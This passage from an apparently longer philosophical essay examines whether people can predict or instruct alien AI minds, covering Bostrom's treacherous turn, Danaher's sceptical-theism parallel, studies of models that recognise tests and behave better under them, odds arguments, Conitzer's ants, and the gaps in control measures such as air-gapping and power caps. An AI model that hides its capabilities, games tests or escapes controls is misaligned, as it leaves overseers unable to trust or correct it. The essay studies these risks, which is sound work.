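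That leads to a dilemma about AI as capable as people. If it thinks largely as people do, they can understand it in this familiar way. But engineers could copy it, speed it up and let thousands of copies share their best ideas, so it might soon be far more capable than its makers. If it shares few of the processes behind human thought, people will find it hard to understand. It might have something like the idea of helping a customer, but connect it to such different ideas that it acted in ways nobody expected. People then couldn't predict even the direction of its effects, let alone its next action. Real systems may fall between these extremes, and nobody understands human thought well enough to say exactly which processes matter.

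Even a chess player predicting their own thinking depends on this kind of likeness. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* notes that a player who decides to think for another minute can't know in advance what the thoughts will be, but expects them to be about winning. A player who expected to spend the minute looking for ways to lose would move at once. People can trust their own future thinking in this way because it will come from the same mind, a reason that doesn't apply to an alien mind.

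People who can't follow an alien mind's reasoning could still watch how it behaves and look for patterns. But patterns that people don't understand are likely to break when circumstances change. Turtle hatchlings, for example, usually crawl toward the sea, but near a brightly lit hotel they may crawl toward the lights instead. A very capable mind would probably change its own circumstances often, by learning new things and finding new ways to act.

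The dilemma is less damaging where success is defined independently of the thinking that leads to it. Deep Blue worked very differently from Kasparov's mind, but everyone knew its goal because the rules of chess define winning and its programmers had built it to win. A theorem-prover's results are predictable in the same way, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who finds it. People can therefore predict what a thoroughly alien mind will work toward, as long as they can learn its aim without imagining themselves in its place.

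Outside chess, knowing an intelligence's aim may not be enough to predict the effects that matter to us. A chess player has no reason to mind how Deep Blue wins, but the visitor would mind a great deal if the friend knocked down a cyclist on the way to the airport. Yampolskiy observes that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. A chess program is also limited to moves on the board, but other programs might not be limited to the game they are playing. Someone who had studied only noughts and crosses would predict a draw, but Arbital describes a hypothetical program that turns some of its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

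A system's aim is also harder to know when engineers train the system instead of specifying what it should pursue. Imagine a chess program that trained only on games against beginners and learned to pursue capturing the queen. Beginners who lose their queen nearly always lose the game, so the program would win nearly all its games, and observers would confidently predict that it would keep winning. But if a grandmaster sacrificed a queen to set up checkmate, the program would take the queen and lose.

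## What the argument does to claims of danger and of safety

The chess program that learned to capture queens would mislead its observers by accident. Bostrom warns that a more capable machine could mislead them on purpose, by behaving well under testing until nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety. Danaher argues that this puts Bostrom in the same awkward position as some defenders of belief in God.

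### Sceptical theism and the treacherous turn

The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would presumably allow such suffering only if some greater good required it. The deer's suffering doesn't seem to serve any good, so Rowe took it as evidence that there is no such God. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about good and evil to draw this conclusion, and that God may have a reason humans can't understand.

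Bostrom faced a similar argument from appearances. Critics suggested that engineers could keep an AI in a simulated world, test it many times and release it only if it did no harm. Bostrom replied that an AI with harmful aims could work out what the tests were for and pass them. It might also deliberately fail some of the harder ones to hide how capable it had become. Danaher points out that in both debates, one side infers how things are from how they seem, and the other rejects this inference by appealing to an intelligence far greater than ours.

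Blocking the inference can leave people unable to judge what they should do. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Nearly everyone thinks the walker should untie the child and call an ambulance. But a walker who believes that any suffering might serve some unknown good can't tell whether a rescue would prevent a great evil or a greater good. Several philosophers think this shows that sceptical theism is mistaken, though its defenders disagree.

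Danaher sees a similar problem in Bostrom's reply. If a machine could hide its abilities, one might already be doing so. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. He draws two opposing conclusions from this.

The first is a reductio, an argument that a view must be wrong because it leads to something absurd. Engineers constantly predict a system's behavior from its past behavior, and they are usually right. David Hume pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow, but people still sensibly plan for tomorrow. Danaher suggests that Bostrom has revived Hume's doubt and applied it only to AI. If so, people could still worry about deceptive machines without dismissing the results of careful tests merely because deception is possible.

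The second is an a fortiori argument that if Bostrom's worry is justified, a stronger one is too. If people have little idea what a superintelligence might do, they should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system is deceiving them. They couldn't count on the benefits either, since a machine that helped them for years might still have a harmful plan. Danaher adds that the doubt is greater here than in the case of God, because everything in the world is some evidence about a God who created it, while engineers would see the machine only in an artificial setting.

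Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions. The choice depends on how plausible a merely possible scenario must be before it counts in an argument. He calls this the modal standard and leaves it to others to decide what it should be.

### How much a passed test can show

Some arithmetic makes the question easier to handle. Suppose engineers think a new system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a 40 per cent chance of being openly dangerous and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and hiding it. A safe system passes every test, and so does a deceptive one. An openly dangerous system has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test. After the system has passed *n* tests, the probability that it is safe is

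$$P(\text{safe}\mid n\text{ passes})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.1+0.4\times0.8^{n}}$$

This rises to 78 per cent after ten tests and 83 per cent after twenty, but it never exceeds 83.3 per cent, however many tests the system passes. If the engineers had put the chance of deception at one in a thousand, the limit would have been 99.8 per cent. So testing can still be useful when deception is possible, but a substantial probability of deception sharply limits what tests can show. Danaher's question then becomes what evidence there is that a particular system would deceive its testers.

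Yudkowsky answered Danaher in a passage that the Arbital entry *context disaster* reproduces. He imagines someone who is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would also let a con man steal ten billion from you. Getting them to hand over five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show that they were honest, because a con man would do that too. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as records of the machine's thoughts that would show its first intention to hide them. He also rejects the comparison with theism, because a con man has an obvious reason to be friendly, whereas nobody has explained how malaria could serve a good purpose.

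This is a good reply, but it doesn't help the inconceivability argument. The treacherous turn is plausible because the motive is familiar. The machine wants something and people would stop it if they knew, so it hides its intentions. Danaher supports the a fortiori argument with Warwick's remark about a machine thinking in dimensions nobody can conceive of. If the machine did think that way, people would have no particular reason to expect it to hide anything.

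Häggström tried a different reply in 2015. He argued that sceptical theists believe people are in a hopeless position now, whereas Bostrom was describing a position people might be in later. He dropped this reply when he reached Danaher's point that a deceptive machine might already exist, and called the parallel "highly worrying".

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved in tests, but whose internal activity showed that it often recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed that activity, the model misbehaved more. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the language model Llama-3 that behaves differently when there are signs of a test. In standard tests that examined only its behaviour, it was indistinguishable from a well-behaved model, and more tests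 of the same recognisable kind wouldn't have helped.

A model can recognise a test without planning to deceive the testers, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car without having any larger plan. Models may also misbehave in tests partly because researchers seem to expect it, so a bad result can mislead too. But the treacherous turn requires a machine that can tell when people are testing it, and such machines now exist. The scenario therefore meets a higher modal standard than it did when Danaher wrote. Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of a test, which gives them evidence they couldn't get by watching its ordinary behaviour.

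### Three ways to use the argument

Someone who accepts the inconceivability argument might use it to dismiss fears about AI, to strengthen them, or to reject confident predictions of either danger or safety.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao dismisses claims of danger. He thinks people take human traits they barely understand, such as intentionality and general intelligence, imagine "super" versions of them, and then fear the result. He argues that an AI's ability to look many moves ahead in a game doesn't show that "superintelligence" means anything, since by that measure a printed bus timetable looks a thousand moves ahead. Rao accepts that drones can kill people and that trading programs can lose billions, but regards these as ordinary engineering risks. He thinks a special fear of AI would make sense only if there were something it was like to be the machine and the machine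 had superhuman powers. He considers this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

Rao is right that some of these words are vague. But if the claim that a superintelligence will harm people is meaningless, so is the claim that it won't. His comparison with ghosts is a prediction about future machines, which the vagueness of present terms does not support. He also allows that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention. Measures of goal-directedness apply much the same idea to more capable systems without reference to experience, so he would need to explain where the idea stops making sense. One reader asked what would happen if engineers trained robots that could make plans, invent things and recover from failures. To dismiss the danger, Rao would have to argue that nobody will build such robots, that they won't want to harm people or that they won't be able to.

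The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similarly relaxed conclusion with a shorter argument. He wrote that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press and nobody can foresee those of AI, so we should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* objects that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, their ignorance of its purpose would not be reassuring.

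Other writers think ignorance makes the danger worse. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* compares AI researchers who don't know what will happen to security engineers who don't understand the system they are supposed to protect. The engineers' ignorance would be a bad sign, but only because people know a good deal about computer security, including that attackers exist and that most systems have weaknesses. Someone who says that nothing can be known about an alien mind has no such background knowledge, so they can say that nobody has ruled out a disaster, but not that one is likely.

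People who claim to know nothing about a radically non-human intelligence can still recommend caution, because so much is at stake. But they need some knowledge to decide which option is the cautious one. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) imagines that a frightening accident leads to a ban on powerful AI and that research funding dries up. A powerful AI appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people are worse at controlling it than they would have been without the ban. Someone who claims to know nothing about such machines can't call this scenario unlikely, even if it is.

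Rejecting confident claims on both sides is the only one of the three uses that is fully consistent. But it achieves less than it seems to, because it applies only to minds so strange that words like "goal" might not fit them, and most of the machines people are arguing about may not be that strange.

### Why ignorance does not give even odds

Alexander says that anyone who is totally uncertain whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should put the probability at 50 per cent. By the same reasoning, if an alien intelligence will turn out either good or bad for people and nobody knows which, the chance of a bad outcome would be 50 per cent.

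Suppose someone finds a pack of 52 cards and wonders whether it is in order. The cards can lie in about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> arrangements, and only one is the order the finder has in mind. If every arrangement is equally likely, the pack is almost certainly not in order. If the finder instead treats "in order" and "not in order" as the two equally likely possibilities, the probability that it is in order is one half. The results differ because the two calculations use different partitions, or ways of dividing up what could happen, even though both give equal odds to every possibility.

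The probability of a bad outcome from AI also depends on how the possible futures are divided. If good, bad and largely unchanged futures are equally likely, the chance of a bad one is one third. If all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms are equally likely, human survival is almost impossible, because hardly any of those arrangements contain living people. An unfinished draft, *AGI: The Depth of Our Uncertainty*, sets out to argue from the physics of such arrangements that ignorance implies near-certain doom. But counting arrangements would also imply that turning on a gas heater will almost certainly kill everyone. That conclusion is wrong because a heater changes the present arrangement only slightly. An argument that an AI would change it drastically therefore needs some claim about what the AI would do.

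*counting arguments in ai safety* makes the point with an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw a circle and, inside it, a triangle with three equal sides whose corners touch the circle. How likely is a random line across the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how someone picks the line:

- If they join two random points on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
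- If they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2.
- If they pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line, it is 1/4.

A "random" goal for an AI is just as ambiguous. A reader objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any way of dividing up the possible goals. The post's author replied that this only counts the ways of dividing them, and gave the example of DNA. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a minute fraction might give it legs. Evolution has still produced many intelligent animals with legs, because it doesn't select DNA at random. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but thought it deserves less weight the less it resembles how people actually train AI systems.

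Grossi shows how sensitive such estimates can be to how the possibilities are divided. He discusses a model by Cappelen and two colleagues in which humanity could survive in four ways. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people might ban it, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has an even chance of working when the ones before it fail, the chance that all four fail is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 per cent. Grossi keeps this assumption of ignorance but divides the possibilities differently.

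| How the possibilities are divided | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| Four ways to survive | 6.25% |
| The same, but half the methods of detecting and disabling AI need help from harmless AI | 9.4% |
| The same, but a third of those methods need harmless AI and another third need a ban | 10.4% |
| The original four ways and one unknown way | 3.1% |
| The original four ways and four unknown ways | 0.39% |

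In the second row, for example, half the methods can't work once the attempt to give AI harmless goals has failed. That cuts the chance of detecting and disabling dangerous systems in time from 50 to 25 per cent.

Justifying one partition over another requires knowledge of the process that produces the outcome. The pack of cards is probably in order if it has just come from the factory, but if somebody has shuffled it thoroughly, the finder should treat every arrangement as equally likely. With AI, the relevant knowledge includes how engineers train a system, which behaviour they reward and how similar systems have turned out. Someone who says that none of this is evidence about an alien mind has no grounds for putting the chance of disaster at one half, or at any other figure.

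### Conitzer's ants

So far the difficulty has been predicting what a superintelligence will do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that it will reliably do what people want, and argues that people may still be unable to tell it anything useful. He can't give direct examples of options no human could think of, so he imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans do what the ants want, as far as the ants' concepts can express it.

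In the first of his seven stories, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. The humans never study disease, because no ant could ask them to, and when a disease strikes they don't know what to do. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants' nests. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, since they have no concept of an anteater farm.

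Two tighter rules prevent the farms, but many colonies die under either one. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection to them. If the humans may take only actions that the ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

Looser rules produce stranger results. In one story, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, but never take any ants into space because that would change the anthill. In the last story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some would want to travel near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case, because an ant that understood the question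 would be a very different creature.

This use of the inconceivability argument is harder to answer than the one about prediction. People can accurately describe a machine using concepts it doesn't share, but they can't instruct it to do something they have no concept of. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Minai makes the related claim that generally intelligent machines will sense and act so differently from people that the two will typically have no common framework for agreeing on values.

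But people can ask for things in more general terms than Conitzer's ants can. A patient can ask a doctor for a cure without having heard of antibiotics, and can ask to hear about any serious risks first. The instruction "Keep us alive, and don't make changes we couldn't reverse" would rule out some terrible outcomes that nobody has thought of. It wouldn't specify what a machine should do with options people could never understand, and Conitzer's problem remains for those.

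Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on controlling superintelligence have more limited machines in mind. These might be far better than people at a few things, such as engineering, or imitate people very well without much understanding. Such machines could still be extremely dangerous, but people would have a much better chance of giving them sensible instructions.

### Which safety methods need shared concepts

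Some safety methods work only if people can describe a machine's thoughts or aims correctly, and the inconceivability argument threatens these most.

To call a machine's false statement deceptive rather than mistaken, for example, testers have to say what the machine believed and what it was trying to make them believe. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, points out that tests for deception conflict with advice from some scientists. These scientists warn that people see minds everywhere, and they recommend not counting behaviour as evidence of a mental ability unless there is also a theoretical reason to think the system has it.

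To test for power-seeking, testers need to know what counts as power. They might look for attempts to get money, passwords or extra computers, and overlook something whose value they don't understand, as the miners did with pitchblende.

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the words keep their usual meanings and the model writes down the important steps, and the most advanced models increasingly leave those steps out. Researchers can also look at a model's activations, but they may find a xeno-representation there and be unable to say what it means.

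Other methods depend much less on understanding the machine. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and read its electricity meter without knowing what the machine is thinking. A computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever its goals are. An automatic switch can cut the power when a laboratory gets too hot, whether the machine caused the heat deliberately or a fan failed.

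*trans humeanism the problem of induction revisited* proposes ranking safety methods by how far they rely on the past being a guide to the future, with behavioural tests relying on it most. Using a power switch also relies on the past, because we expect that cutting the current will keep stopping computers, but people have far better evidence for that than for any claim about an alien mind.

These methods still have gaps that a more capable mind might find. A cap on computing power limits how much a machine can calculate, but a cleverer machine can achieve more with the same number of steps. Someone has to decide which physical effects to measure, and instruments chosen for one effect can miss another, as a thermometer would miss a virus. A machine without a network connection might find another way out, like Arbital's hypothetical program that turned some of its circuits into a radio.

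A superintelligence could also get out by having people build its designs. An eleventh-century householder could follow instructions for building an air conditioner without knowing what it would do, and engineers could do the same with a superintelligence's designs. Requiring people to approve each design protects them only if they understand the design. They could refuse to build anything they didn't understand, but they would then lose many of the benefits, like the ants whose human servants were not allowed to use the antifungal drug.
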